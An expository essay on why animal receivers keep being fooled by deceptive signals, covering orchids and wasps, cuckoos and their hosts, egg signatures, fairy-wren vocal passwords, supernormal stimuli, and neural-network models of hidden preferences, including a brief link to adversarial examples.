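### Four explanations of persistence

The simplest explanation is *evolutionary lag*. A better defence is possible and would increase fitness, but the necessary mutations have not yet appeared or spread. The rival explanation is *equilibrium*, the kind of stable balance that Wiley described, in which a stricter receiver would be worse off.

Both explanations are compatible with a receiver that is fooled today, so deciding between them requires comparing more and less choosy individuals in the same population. The population is lagging if choosier males leave more offspring, and at or near a balance if they leave fewer. For sexually deceived insects, that evidence was still missing when Lehtonen and Whitehead wrote in 2014, and they called for studies of how selection acts on receivers' behaviour.

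Comparing populations that have and have not lived with the exploiter is easier but less conclusive. The dupe wasps from orchid sites behaved more sparingly, but this could be an evolved defence, a learned one or a mistake. Lehtonen and Whitehead note that place avoidance in male *Neozeleboria* might also be a response to deception, or simply part of how these insects look for mates. A male that has just searched a spot may do better elsewhere, whether he found a flower or a female there.

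A third explanation is that most receivers seldom meet their exploiters. A defence against a rare danger brings little benefit, so selection favours it only weakly. Mökkönen and Lindstedt (2016), in *The evolutionary ecology of deception*, conclude that deceptive tactics usually succeed by being rare. Tongue orchids may be an exception. Gaskett and colleagues found that the orchid species that provoke ejaculation had the highest pollination success, which suggests that wasps visit them often. But selection on the wasps depends on how many flowers each male visits, which pollination success doesn't measure. If wasps greatly outnumber orchids, most flowers could be pollinated even though most males never meet one.

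The fourth explanation is the *life-dinner principle*, which the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described in 1979. A rabbit that loses a race with a fox loses its life, while a fox that loses only misses a dinner, so selection for speed should be stronger on rabbits. By the same reasoning, selection should be stronger on a deceptive orchid than on the wasp it deceives. *Cryptostylis ovata* can set seed only if it deceives male wasps, its sole pollinators, while the wasp risks only some time and sperm.

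For bolas spiders and *Photuris* fireflies, the same reasoning predicts that the victims should have the advantage, since they stand to lose their lives and the predator only a meal. Yet males still approach the predators. That reasoning compares the stakes of a single encounter, but selection also depends on how often encounters happen. A bolas spider must lure moths repeatedly to survive, whereas a given male moth may never come near one. If so, the spider's ancestors all succeeded at luring moths, while few of the moth's ancestors ever had to resist a lure. An estimate of the share of male moths that die this way would show whether these encounters are rare enough to explain the moths' lack of defences.

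### A mathematical model in which receivers give up

Lehtonen and Whitehead built a mathematical model of when mimics and receivers would reach a stable balance. It uses the same pair of bell curves as the earlier signal detection example, with real females centred on 0 and mimics on *x*, so *x* = 0 means a perfect copy. The male accepts anything within a distance *y* of 0, so a smaller *y* makes him choosier.

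A male's fitness is the number of real matings he gains divided by the resources, such as time and energy, that he spends per encounter. Suppose that a share *m* of the signals he meets come from mimics, and that he accepts real females with probability *a* and mimics with probability *b*. A real mating costs 1 unit, being fooled costs *k* and rejecting anything costs *r*. His fitness is then

w = (1 − m)a / [(1 − m)a + mbk + r((1 − m)(1 − a) + m(1 − b))].

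Suppose half of all encounters are with mimics, *k* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.1, so that being fooled uses almost as much of a male's resources as a real mating. Against a perfect mimic, a male who accepts everything has a fitness of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.45), or about 0.53. A male who accepts only half of what he meets has a fitness of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.225 + 0.05), or about 0.48. Choosiness lowers his fitness because it cuts his matings and his mistakes by the same proportion, and each rejection uses additional resources.

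This holds however common the mimics are. When the copy is perfect, *a* equals *b*, and the formula simplifies to

w = (1 − m) / [(1 − m) + mk + r(1 − a)/a].

The last term shrinks as *a* grows, so as long as rejection carries any penalty, the male does best by accepting everything, whatever the values of *m* and *k*.

Against a poor mimic, choosiness pays. If *x* = 3 and *y* = 1.5, the male accepts 87% of females and only 7% of mimics, and his fitness rises to about 0.84. The formula also gives the best he can do as the mimic improves:

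| Mimic's distance from the original (*x*) | Real females the best male rejects | Mimics he accepts | His fitness | Fitness if he accepted everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 5% | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 28% | 18% | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 25% | 54% | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 88% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.53 | 0.53 |

As the mimic comes to look more like a real female, the male at first becomes choosier and rejects more real females. Once the resemblance is close enough, he loses more by rejecting real females than he gains by avoiding mimics, and he becomes less choosy again. Lehtonen and Whitehead describe such receivers as "giving up". A species that looks defenceless today may therefore have been choosy in the past, so its lack of resistance is not by itself evidence of evolutionary lag.

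The mimic evolves too. Its fitness is the sum of its chance of fooling a male and a baseline, β, that it can gain without mimicry, multiplied by a factor that falls as the copy gets closer. A perfect copy reduces fitness by a fraction *c*. Lehtonen and Whitehead tracked *x* and *y* as each changed in the direction that increased its owner's fitness.

In the model, when mimicry reduced the mimics' fitness only slightly, they became accurate and the receivers stopped discriminating, even if being fooled greatly reduced the receivers' own fitness. This fits the many deceivers that use scent, which can be easy to copy. An orchid may need to change only slightly the waxy chemicals it already makes, and some pheromones have only one or a few ingredients. When the fitness losses were intermediate on both sides, mimics that already resembled the original became accurate, and the others lost their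 mimicry altogether. When both losses were high, the receivers won outright. The share of encounters that involved mimics affected how choosy the receivers became along the way but not the final outcome, which counts against the rarity of mimics as a full explanation for continued exploitation. However, the model leaves out chance, which in a real population can eliminate a defence that selection favours only weakly.

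Receivers stayed choosy when mimicry greatly reduced the mimic's fitness and the mimic had few other sources of fitness. The mimic then remained imperfect, and receivers continued to reject some of the fakes. Lehtonen and Whitehead see this as an example of the life-dinner principle, since the mimic's life now depends on mimicry. A mimic that fools nobody has a fitness of β, and a perfect mimic that fools every male has a fitness of (β + 1)(1 − *c*), where *c* is the fraction of fitness lost to mimicry. If β is 1, perfect mimicry is worth having only if it takes less than half of the mimic's fitness, but if β is 0.25, it can take up to 80%.

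The South African daisy *Gorteria diffusa* may still be in a contest with the bee flies it deceives. Some forms of the daisy have raised black spots that male flies mistake for females. De Jager and Ellis (2014), in *Costs of deception and learned resistance in deceptive interactions*, found that the daisies can make it harder and slower for males to find real females. Males appear to learn to tell the spots from females, and Lehtonen and Whitehead suggest that the mimicry may not yet be accurate enough for the flies to give up.

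Responding can still be worthwhile when mimics exploit it. In the worked example, a male's fitness is 1 without mimics, 0.91 when perfect mimics make up a tenth of his encounters, and 0.53 when they make up half. A male who rejected everything would have no offspring. The model therefore supports the claim that exploitation can persist after the receiver adapts, but not the claim that the losses outweigh the benefits of responding.

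Several of the model's assumptions favour the mimic. One is that a fooled male never loses more than the value of one real mating, which is far too low for a moth that may be eaten by a bolas spider. Assuming a larger loss would make no difference if the mimic copied the scent perfectly, because a moth that ignored half of all scents would halve both his danger and his matings, and other hazards could kill him while he waited. If the copy were imperfect, a larger loss would make choosiness more valuable, so the model may underestimate how strongly prey resist before the mimicry becomes accurate.

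The receiver in the model also has only one cue. If a male wasp used both scent and some independent feature of real females, the orchid would have to copy both, and copying the second might take substantial resources. Finally, the signal being mimicked cannot change in the model. Lehtonen and Whitehead acknowledge that females might evolve more elaborate signals, and males a preference for them, until the mimics could no longer keep up. Some birds have escaped brood parasites by changing the appearance of their own eggs, a response the model does not allow.

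## Species that escape their exploiters

In the model of wasps and orchids, every real female gives off the same scent, so an orchid that copies it perfectly can fool any male. The fork-tailed drongo, an African songbird, is harder to fool because its eggs differ from female to female. They range from white to reddish brown and from plain to heavily blotched, but each female lays only one kind throughout her life. The African cuckoo, which specialises in parasitising drongos, lays eggs with the same range of appearance, but any one cuckoo's egg can match only some drongos' eggs.

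Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, measured how well this variation protects drongos at a site in Zambia. The mimicry was close to perfect on average. A statistical classifier using colour and pattern correctly identified 65% of cuckoo eggs and 67% of drongo eggs, compared with 50% for guessing. To test what drongos reject, the researchers replaced an egg in each of 114 nests with another drongo's egg, choosing similar-looking eggs where they could. The drongos rejected 76 of the 114 replacements. The overall difference in pattern explained their choices better than any single feature did.

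Lund and colleagues then paired real cuckoo and drongo eggs at random 1,000 times and used the experimental results to predict how often drongos would reject the cuckoo egg. The predicted rate was 93.7%. It would be only 35.9% if every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo the average cuckoo egg. The exact figures are uncertain because the sample included just 28 cuckoo eggs, but the gap between them is large.

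At that rate, an African cuckoo laying 20 eggs a year would have about one accepted and, after losses to predators, produce one fledgling every four years. A common cuckoo laying as many eggs would produce more than five fledglings a year. Over a life of eight or nine years, the African cuckoo would produce about two fledglings, enough to sustain the population only if nearly all survived to breed. Yet African cuckoos are still common. Lund and colleagues suggest that cuckoos from areas with less discriminating drongos may be replenishing the local population. The prediction may also underestimate the cuckoo's success.

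Cuckoos still parasitise the drongos. The researchers found cuckoo eggs in 17% of nests, and probably missed some that drongos had already thrown out. But if drongos rejected 94% of the cuckoo eggs found, only about one nest in a hundred would keep one.

### Eggs that carry a signature

Biologists call an individually distinctive appearance a *signature*. According to *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*, a signature should work best when eggs differ between females but look alike within each clutch. When females lay different-looking eggs, a parasite's egg is less likely to match a clutch by chance. When a female's eggs look alike, she can reject an egg that differs only slightly without endangering her own.

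Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, compared three small Zambian warblers, two of which are current hosts of the cuckoo finch. They combined ten measurements of colour, brightness and pattern into a single number for how much two eggs differ, and tested each species with eggs from other females of the same species. For each species, a quarter of the rejected eggs differed from the bird's own by less than the amount in the third column below, so a lower number means a more discriminating bird.

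| Species | Average difference between females' eggs | Small difference that still led to rejection | Predicted rejection of cuckoo finch eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tawny-flanked prinia | 0.65 | 0.47 | 49% |
| Rattling cisticola | 0.46 | 0.37 | no known parasitism at the site |
| Red-faced cisticola | 0.38 | 0.28 | 52% |

The prinia has the most varied eggs and the crudest discrimination, and the reverse is true of the red-faced cisticola. Both would accept about half of the cuckoo finch's eggs, so neither has escaped. Dixit and colleagues later estimated that prinias would accept only 35% of real cuckoo finch eggs, but they used a different statistical model, so the lower figure does not show that the birds improved.

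Prinias may also be able to detect parasitic eggs better than they do. They rely on the features that differ most between their own eggs and the parasite's, but the University of Cambridge reports that they seem to ignore the fine scribbles found only on prinia eggs.

A signature is more informative when its features vary independently. Zitting cisticola eggs, for example, vary in three two-way features: blue or white shells, small speckles or large blotches, and dark or pale markings. Independent variation would produce eight types of egg, but dark blotches never occur, so there are only six, which are easier for a parasite to match than eight would be.

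Caves, Stevens and colleagues (2015), in *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures with elevated information*, measured information content as *entropy*, which is higher when an egg's appearance is less predictable. For features that follow bell curves, entropy is

H = constant + Σ ln σᵢ + ½ ln det R.

Here σᵢ is the spread of feature i among females, and R is the table of correlations between features. Its determinant, det R, is 1 when the features are uncorrelated and falls towards 0 as they become more strongly correlated. For two features with correlation r, det R is 1 − r². A correlation of 0.9 lowers the entropy by 0.83, as much as cutting the spread of one feature by 56%.

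Caves and colleagues applied this measure to nine features of the eggs of 22 African species, 12 of them parasitised. Entropy was on average 0.9 higher in the parasitised species on the study's scale, with a standard deviation of 0.8 within each group. Their features varied more and were less correlated. The difference in variation contributed more to the gap, but the difference in correlation was more consistent, remaining significant under all three of the study's ways of classifying species as parasitised.

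This comparison alone cannot show that parasites caused the variation, since parasites might instead survive best on species with varied eggs. Village weavers provide better evidence. Caves and colleagues cite research finding that eggs became less varied within 200 years in two populations living without the cuckoo that parasitises weavers in Africa.

### Strong rejecters with few parasites

The rattling cisticola is a known host of the cuckoo finch elsewhere in Africa, but at the Zambian site, where it is common, none of 211 breeding records includes a cuckoo finch egg. In experiments by Spottiswoode and Stevens, it rejected 23 of 37 eggs laid by other rattling cisticolas, which are probably harder to spot than a parasite's would be. They think it is likely a former host whose defences defeated the cuckoo finch. Its eggs are fairly varied and its discrimination is fairly fine, so it may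 have succeeded by using both defences.

Three species of Chinese bunting also reject foreign eggs, though they almost never find them in their nests. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Brood parasitism and egg recognition in three bunting hosts of the cuckoos*, found one parasitic egg in 115 nests of the yellow-throated bunting, one in 222 nests of the south rock bunting and one in 25 nests of the crested bunting. When the researchers added blue clay eggs, the birds rejected them in 89% of nests for each of the first two species and 100% for the crested bunting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the buntings once faced heavy parasitism and kept their defence after it ended.

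However, blue clay eggs look nothing like bunting eggs, so rejecting them is weak evidence that buntings could recognise a real cuckoo egg. Cuckoos parasitise between 34% and 66% of Oriental reed warbler nests in northern China, even though these warblers also reject crude fakes. In *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, Yan, Wang and Liang (2025) found that the warblers rejected 35 of 37 plain budgerigar eggs but accepted all 30 eggs from other warblers. Buntings might likewise accept a well-matched cuckoo egg. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, buntings may even reject clay eggs as part of keeping the nest clean, in which case the rejections would be little evidence of past parasitism.

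How long a defence lasts without parasites also varies. The reed warblers of Wicken Fen relaxed theirs within about a decade as cuckoos declined, but the red-billed leiothrix, an Asian songbird introduced to Hawaii, still rejects foreign eggs there. *Oriental reed warblers retain strong egg recognition abilities during the nestling stage* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeats one explanation for why a defence might last, that being able to recognise foreign eggs may do a bird almost no harm when there are none to recognise. The Oriental reed warblers in the study rarely made mistakes about eggs, so keeping the ability probably does them little harm. The reed warblers of Wicken Fen, a different species, have more reason to relax their defence, because a reed warbler trying to remove a well-matched cuckoo egg often picks one of its own.

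### A password learned in the egg

The superb fairy-wren of Australia usually accepts the egg of its parasite, Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, but sometimes abandons the chick. By then the chick has thrown out the wren's own brood. Abandoning the chick still saves the parents about two weeks of feeding and may leave them time to nest again.

Colombelli-Négrel, Hauber and colleagues (2012), in *Embryonic Learning of Vocal Passwords in Superb Fairy-Wrens*, found a way that fairy-wren parents might recognise a cuckoo chick. A mother calls to her eggs while incubating them, and her chicks later beg with a call that contains key elements of hers. To test whether chicks learn or inherit the call, the researchers moved eggs between nests. The chicks' calls resembled their foster mother's more than their genetic mother's, and the calls of cuckoo chicks were the least similar. Adults also responded more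 to recorded begging calls from chicks in their own nest than to those of other fairy-wrens or cuckoos.

Cuckoo chicks may learn the call less well than wren chicks because they hear too little of it before hatching. *A MOTHER'S SECRET PASSWORD* reports that wren embryos hear the call for about five days and cuckoo embryos for only about two. Wren chicks whose mothers call more often copy the call more reliably.

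Later work supports some parts of this account more strongly than others. In *Nestling Begging Calls Resemble Maternal Vocal Signatures When Mothers Call Slowly*, Kleindorfer, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) recorded 125 females from eight related species and found such calls in all eight. When parts of the call were played to superb fairy-wren embryos, their heart rates changed more if the recording included the mother's signature element. Across the eight species, chicks copied their mothers better when the mothers called more slowly. These results fit the idea that mothers teach their embryos, but Kleindorfer and colleagues still listed whether vocal learning begins before hatching as an open question in the field.

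How well the password works as a defence is less certain. National Geographic's *Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks* notes that cuckoos were scarce where the 2012 research took place, and that in earlier fieldwork only 40% of wrens abandoned nests with a cuckoo chick. Some of those wrens may have been responding to another cue. *Host response to cuckoo song is predicted by the future risk* notes that hosts also abandon single nestlings, and a cuckoo that has evicted its nestmates is always alone.

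A password differs from an egg signature in what an impostor has to do. A cuckoo finch egg must look right, and it may do so by luck, because some host in the area lays eggs like it. A cuckoo chick must produce a call that depends on which nest it is in, so sounding like a typical wren is not enough. The secret is poorly kept, though, because the mother repeats it next to the cuckoo's egg. A cuckoo that hatched later or learned faster might acquire it. (Software that authenticates a sender also checks for a secret, but tries to keep eavesdroppers from learning it.)

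Bronze-cuckoo chicks can change their calls after hatching. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes chicks that at first begged like fairy-wren chicks. After researchers moved them to buff-rumped thornbill nests, their calls gradually came to resemble those of thornbill chicks. This change may come too late to fool a fairy-wren that decides soon after a chick hatches whether to accept it.

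Few hosts are known to reject parasitic chicks. In 1993, the biologist Arnon Lotem proposed that this is because learning to recognize chicks is risky. A bird that learned what its chicks look like from a first brood consisting of a lone cuckoo would reject its own chicks in later years. A fairy-wren mother avoids this danger because her chicks learn from her. Another Australian host, the large-billed gerygone, also accepts cuckoo eggs but drags live cuckoo hatchlings out of its nest.

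### Signals that are hard to fake

A receiver can also protect itself by relying on signals that would reduce a deceiver's fitness more than the response would increase it. Suppose a response adds V to the sender's fitness, and producing the signal subtracts h from an honest sender's fitness and c from a deceiver's. Honest senders will signal and deceivers will not if h < V < c. The signal gives no protection if h and c are equal, because a loss large enough to deter deceivers would deter honest senders too. The orchids that fool wasps succeed because c is small for them.

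Other signals are hard to fake because the signaler's body limits them. A large male toad can croak at a lower pitch than a small one, and rivals use the pitch to judge whether he is worth fighting. A small toad cannot enlarge his voice box, but he may be able to deepen his croak a little, and so exaggerate his size, by calling from a cold spot.

A deceptive signal may become an honest one. The male swordtail characin, a small South American fish, has a flag-like lure on a thread attached to his gill cover. It resembles food, and a female that bites at it comes close enough to mate. At first, such a lure need not indicate anything about the male. But if healthy males can grow and display better lures than sick ones, females that prefer good lures will tend to get healthier mates. Selection could then maintain the preference even if females stopped mistaking the lure for food.

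This last step is hypothetical for the characin, but something like it seems to have happened in the goodeids, a family of Mexican fish. Males of some species have a worm-like yellow band on the tail. In species with the most conspicuous bands, females appear to have largely stopped treating the band as food while remaining attracted to males that have it.

### Bias in the record

Biologists mostly study exploitation that is still going on, which makes persistence look more common than it is. If nine out of ten parasites lost their host after 10,000 years, the tenth kept it for a million, and new associations arose at a steady rate, a biologist surveying them at any one time would find that 92% were the long-lasting kind.

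Parasitism can also go unrecorded when hosts defend themselves well. Zitting cisticolas usually remove a foreign egg within a day, so a researcher who visits the nest later may record it as unparasitised. Spottiswoode and Stevens could not rule out undetected parasitism of the rattling cisticola. Caves and colleagues had the same difficulty classifying their 22 species. They counted the rattling cisticola as unparasitised, but its egg features were less correlated than those of most of the other warblers. If they misclassified former hosts as unparasitised, they would have underestimated the effect of parasitism on eggs.

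A count of escapes can also be too high. A species that rejects foreign eggs may never have had a specialist parasite, and a real former host may have lost its parasite for reasons other than its defences. Cuckoos at Wicken Fen declined while the warblers there were becoming less likely to reject foreign eggs, so egg rejection probably didn't cause the decline.

An escape may also be temporary, because a parasite may return with a different kind of deception. It might lay eggs that are hard to see. Ma and colleagues put a white clay egg and a black one in separate dark-lined nests beside the nests of Oriental reed warblers. In 22 of the 30 trials in which the birds rejected an egg, they rejected the white one first. An adult parasite can also disguise itself. *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird* presents evidence that female cuckoo finches mimic a harmless bird,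 the bishop, although prinias have evolved generalised defences in response.

The defence may erode. Dixit and colleagues point out that when eggs come in a few distinct types and the parasite copies those types, a female with an intermediate egg has an advantage. As such females multiply, the distinct types that made the population's errors so rare could merge.

A fair count of escapes would have to include every species that a given parasite has exploited or tried and failed to exploit. It would need estimates of when each association began and ended, a way to tell hosts that drove off a parasite from hosts whose parasite disappeared for other reasons, and tests with eggs as convincing as the parasite's own. The comparative studies here supply only parts of this. Caves and colleagues compare many species but classify them mainly by recent records. Spottiswoode and Stevens test three species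 closely but say that tracing how the defences evolved would require a wider range of species, placed on a family tree. Croston and Hauber put the number of cowbird hosts that reject its eggs at only about 26, but that count of species with a defence doesn't show how many others the cowbird has already lost.

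## Responses that selection and training never tested

Cuckoo eggs and orchid scents succeed because they resemble something the receiver has good reason to accept. A sender can also exploit how a receiver responds to something new. Animals respond to objects that neither they nor their ancestors ever encountered, and sometimes prefer them to the real thing. The biologist Niko Tinbergen called an artificial signal that draws a stronger response than any natural one a *supernormal stimulus*. His best-known example is an oystercatcher that preferred a giant artificial egg to a normal-sized one.

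### Tinbergen's dummies

Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, argued that an animal's innate responses depend on only a few features of a situation. Male sticklebacks guarding their territory attacked crude dummies with red undersides much more fiercely than realistic ones without red. In courtship, males responded most to the swollen belly of a female full of eggs. They invariably courted a crude dummy with a swollen belly but responded little to a dead female with a normal belly.

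That dummy outdid a dead female, not a live one ready to spawn, so it was not strictly supernormal. But Tinbergen's account suggests how a dummy could outdo the live animal too. Male grayling butterflies chase females that are dark, close and fluttering. When a white paper model glided past, painting it dark increased its appeal about as much as making it flutter. The males seemed to add up the features and respond only to the total. A dummy with one feature exaggerated beyond anything in nature could then score higher than a real animal, even if it lacked some of the others. The orchids that give off ten times as much pheromone as a female wasp may benefit from a similar effect.

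Experiments with dummies are easy to get wrong. Herring gull chicks peck at the red patch on a parent's beak, and later writers often cited Tinbergen as showing that they prefer red. In his original data, however, the chicks pecked more at a model with a black patch. Tinbergen later attributed this to having shown them the red-patched model more often than the others, and adjusted his figures. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran the experiment both ways. The red-patched model drew the most pecks when all the models appeared equally often, but when it appeared more often than the others, the chicks lost interest in it and it did not come first. The results show that Tinbergen's correction was about right and that a strong response to a dummy can fade with exposure.

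### Why selection leaves these responses alone

The usual evolutionary explanation comes from Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*: natural selection can correct an animal's responses only to stimuli that actually occur. A little algebra makes this precise. Let p(s) be how often a receiver meets signal s, r(s) the strength of its response, and v(r, s) what that response is worth to it. Its average payoff is

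W = Σ p(s) v(r(s), s),

and a small change in its response to one signal changes W by p(s) times the change in v. If the signal never occurs, p(s) is zero and the response to it makes no difference to fitness. A bird that always prefers the larger of two eggs loses nothing by this as long as no nest contains an egg too big to be real.

This explains why a mistaken response could survive, but not why the response to an unfamiliar signal should be strong instead of weak. Learning to tell two things apart can supply the direction. Suppose that males of a bird's own species have tails 10 cm long and males of a similar species have tails 8 cm long. The bird learns to approach the first and avoid the second, and each lesson spreads to similar lengths. Its response to a tail of length x might then be

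exp[−(x − 10)²/8] − ½ exp[−(x − 8)²/8].

The bird responds most strongly to a tail of about 10.6 cm, a length it has never seen. This response is 6% stronger than its response to a 10 cm tail. Psychologists call this *peak shift*. *Endless forms of sexual selection* describes it alongside "open-ended" responses, which keep growing as the trait becomes more extreme. Experiments with domestic chickens support the general idea. *Biased generalization of salient traits drives the evolution of warning signals* reports that the birds' responses favoured exaggerated versions of a difference between two kinds of prey more strongly when that difference was more noticeable.

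### The argument for hidden preferences

In 1993, the biologists Anthony Arak and Magnus Enquist turned this idea into a general argument about recognition. They called a receiver's untested responses *hidden preferences*. The argument runs as follows:

1. Many different recognition mechanisms would do equally well on the signals a receiver has met so far.
2. These mechanisms differ in how they respond to signals the receiver has never met.
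3. The number of possible signals is vast, so the receiver has met only a tiny fraction of them.
4. Therefore some signal it has never met will draw a stronger response than any it has.

The premises are hard to dispute. One bird might respond more strongly the longer a tail is, and another most strongly at exactly 10 cm. Both would choose correctly between 8 cm and 10 cm but disagree about a tail of 20 cm. A coloured pattern of just 25 squares illustrates the third premise. If each square has its red, green and blue either on or off, there are about 4 × 10²² possible patterns, and an animal that saw a new one every second for 80 years would see only 2.5 billion.

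The conclusion doesn't quite follow, however. The bird that responds most strongly to 10 cm tails has no hidden preference for longer ones. If a receiver's response weakened in every direction away from familiar signals, no unfamiliar signal could draw a stronger response than the familiar ones. The same would be true if a familiar signal already drew the strongest response the animal could give. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that real recognition systems do not work in these ways, and only evidence about such systems can support it.

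In *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses* (1993), Enquist and Arak studied artificial neural networks and concluded that recognition mechanisms have "inevitable biases in response". They suggested that these biases might be enough to explain the elaborate ornaments of many male animals. Szegedy and his colleagues reported adversarial examples in deep neural networks 20 years later.

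In 1994 Enquist and Arak applied the idea to symmetry. Their artificial receiver had a "retina" of seven by seven cells, each sensitive to red, green and blue. The cells fed 15 artificial neurons, which fed a final neuron that gave a yes-or-no output. The receiver had to distinguish a signal, a five-by-five pattern of coloured squares, from other patterns, each shown in different positions and orientations. The researchers made small random changes to the network and the signal, repeatedly keeping those that improved recognition. The networks became almost perfect at the task, and the signals evolved pure, bright colours and marked symmetry. Enquist and Arak proposed that symmetrical patterns in nature might be a by-product of the need to recognise things from any angle.

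In this simulation, the signal and the network both gain from accurate recognition, so neither exploits the other. The simulation can show that a receiver's biases shape signals, but not whether a sender could use those biases against the receiver.

### Were the networks too simple?

The biologists Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected in 1995 that such small networks may not behave like the recognition systems of real animals. They doubted that the networks' responses to exaggerated signals closely resembled peak shift or responses to supernormal stimuli. They also suspected that the preference for symmetry was an artefact of how Enquist and Arak had set up the model.

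In *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models* (1996), Bullock and Cliff tested the second suspicion by rebuilding the simulation. With the original settings, symmetrical signals evolved. But those settings showed the networks each pattern only at quarter turns, while real objects appear at every angle. When Bullock and Cliff used 16 orientations instead of four, the signals became more uniform, tending towards a single bold colour. Even signals that began with perfect mirror symmetry lost their pattern. The networks had a preference for uniformity, which the quarter turns had made look like a preference for complex symmetry.

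The bright colours may have been partly an artefact too. Whenever a random change pushed a colour beyond the permitted range, the program set it to the nearest extreme. Colours near the extremes therefore changed less often, which could have kept them there.

Bullock and Cliff call their result in *The Role of 'Hidden Preferences' in the Artificial Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals* "purely negative". It removes one explanation of symmetry but offers none for plain colours. The networks still had hidden preferences, which depended on the training and on where each network started. In some runs, the signal began as one solid colour and evolved into another because the network happened to favour the second.

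In a much larger simulation, Laan and de Polavieja (2018, *Sensory cheating*) trained a convolutional network, a layered network widely used to recognise images, to judge the size of a bird. They made 40,000 training and test images by placing a model bird in natural scenes at random positions and angles. Larger animals usually win contests, so a bird that looks bigger than it is might scare off a rival. The researchers then altered the bird's plumage step by step, each time changing its pixels in the direction that most increased the network's estimate of its size.

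The birds came to look considerably larger to the network. Their edges grew stronger, their centres grew fainter, and they took on colours absent from the training images. Plumage designed to fool one network usually fooled four others trained from different random settings. It did not fool a network that had barely begun training, which suggests the weakness came from learning the task. Laan and de Polavieja also found plumage that worked at every viewing distance they tried.

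This result partly answers the complaint about simplicity, because a larger network still had exploitable biases after training on natural scenes with birds at many angles. But those biases were for strong edges and odd colours, which supports Bullock and Cliff on another point. These simulations give no evidence that all receivers share one hidden preference.

No one yet knows whether a real bird would misjudge the altered plumage. Buckner notes that deep networks and the visual systems of monkeys seem to extract similar features at comparable stages of processing, which makes the larger network a better stand-in for an animal than the small ones were. But the second premise of the hidden-preference argument is that mechanisms that agree on familiar signals can disagree about unfamiliar ones. If so, a network could match a brain on ordinary scenes and still have different hidden preferences.

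The cheating in this simulation also did less harm than one might expect. All three sizes of bird exaggerated, but the larger ones had more pixels to alter and gained more. A small bird therefore still looked smaller than a medium one, and the smaller bird in a contest still retreated. The three sizes were far apart, though, and the smaller of two similar birds might have looked larger. The network also could not adapt, and Laan and de Polavieja say that their model may suit cases in which plumage evolves much faster than recognition.

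### Biases that come from other uses

Better evidence about real animals comes from models of known nerve circuits. *A small, computationally flexible network produces the phenotypic diversity of song recognition* modelled how the cricket *Gryllus bimaculatus* recognises song. Some of the cricket's neurons respond less as a tone continues, probably because this saves energy or makes recognition less sensitive to loudness. As a side effect, the circuit favours songs made of short pulses with long pauses. A bias of the kind Enquist and Arak described can therefore arise in a realistic circuit. But katydids, relatives of crickets, seem to have avoided this bias, perhaps because their circuits suppress long tones less or have a different design.

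Biologists speak of *sensory exploitation* when a signal evolves to take advantage of a response the receiver already had. That response may be a hidden preference that was never used before, or it may be useful in another context. *When less is more* gives the example of sexual ornaments whose colour, shape or movement triggers a response that evolved for finding food. Endler and Basolo (1998) place both kinds within a broader process they call *sensory drive*, in which predictable features of the environment and of nervous systems push signals to evolve in particular directions.

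A receiver should be able to lose a response more easily if it doesn't need that response for anything else. A female fish that stopped responding to worm-like shapes would avoid a deceptive male but might also go hungry, so selection preserves that response. She would lose nothing by giving up a response with no other use, so selection could remove it as soon as a sender began to exploit it.

### Short-lived biases, constantly replaced

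Selection can remove an exploited hidden preference, but new ones can evolve in its place. In *The evolution of exploitation and honesty in animal communication*, David Krakauer and Johnstone (1995) simulated signallers and receivers evolving together, again using neural networks as receivers. Any one exploitable bias disappeared soon after signallers began to take advantage of it, because p(s) in the formula for W had risen above zero and selection could now act on the response. But selection and random drift kept changing the networks, which gave them new untested responses, and signallers then found some of those.

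Exploitation persisted in this simulation even though each instance was brief. In the case of the wasps and orchids, by contrast, the same deception may last because resisting it would harm the wasps too much.

Honest and exploitative signals also coexisted, provided that producing a signal reduced the signaller's fitness. This penalty ensured that receivers got some reliable information, so they benefited from continuing to respond, which left them open to exploitation. When signalling carried no penalty, honesty collapsed and receivers quickly evolved to ignore signals. The receivers' hidden preferences then shrank, leaving signallers with less to exploit. Lehtonen and Whitehead's male wasps, by contrast, stopped discriminating and accepted everything.

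These receivers were artificial networks too, so Dawkins and Guilford's doubts apply to them. The simulation does not estimate how quickly new biases appear in any animal. But it does show that a receiver can fix every weakness that senders find and still never run out of weaknesses.

Exploitation can also turn into honest signalling, as seems to have happened with the goodeids' tail bands. *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses* (Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues, 2024) describes another case, in which receivers kept responding in the same way to the cue that the signal copied.

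Learning may protect some of a receiver's inherited responses from exploitation but not others. Tinbergen described an experiment in which a male cichlid fish raised alone courted a silvery ball, while males raised among their own kind never courted a dummy, however lifelike. Experience had evidently removed a bias towards crude imitations in courtship, but simple dummies could still trigger fighting in all the fish.

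Kamo, Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The evolution of signal form*, compared learned and inherited recognition in simulations. They reject the idea that exaggerated signals evolve because receivers learn them faster, since a sender would bear the whole burden of exaggerating while rival senders benefited equally from what the receiver learned. The idea could work only if the senders were relatives, or if the same sender and receiver met repeatedly. Biases in recognition can favour exaggeration without either condition, and in some circumstances signals became more exaggerated when receivers learned their responses than when they inherited them. Learning still leaves some responses untested, because an animal can learn only from the signals it meets.

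### How far the parallel with adversarial examples goes

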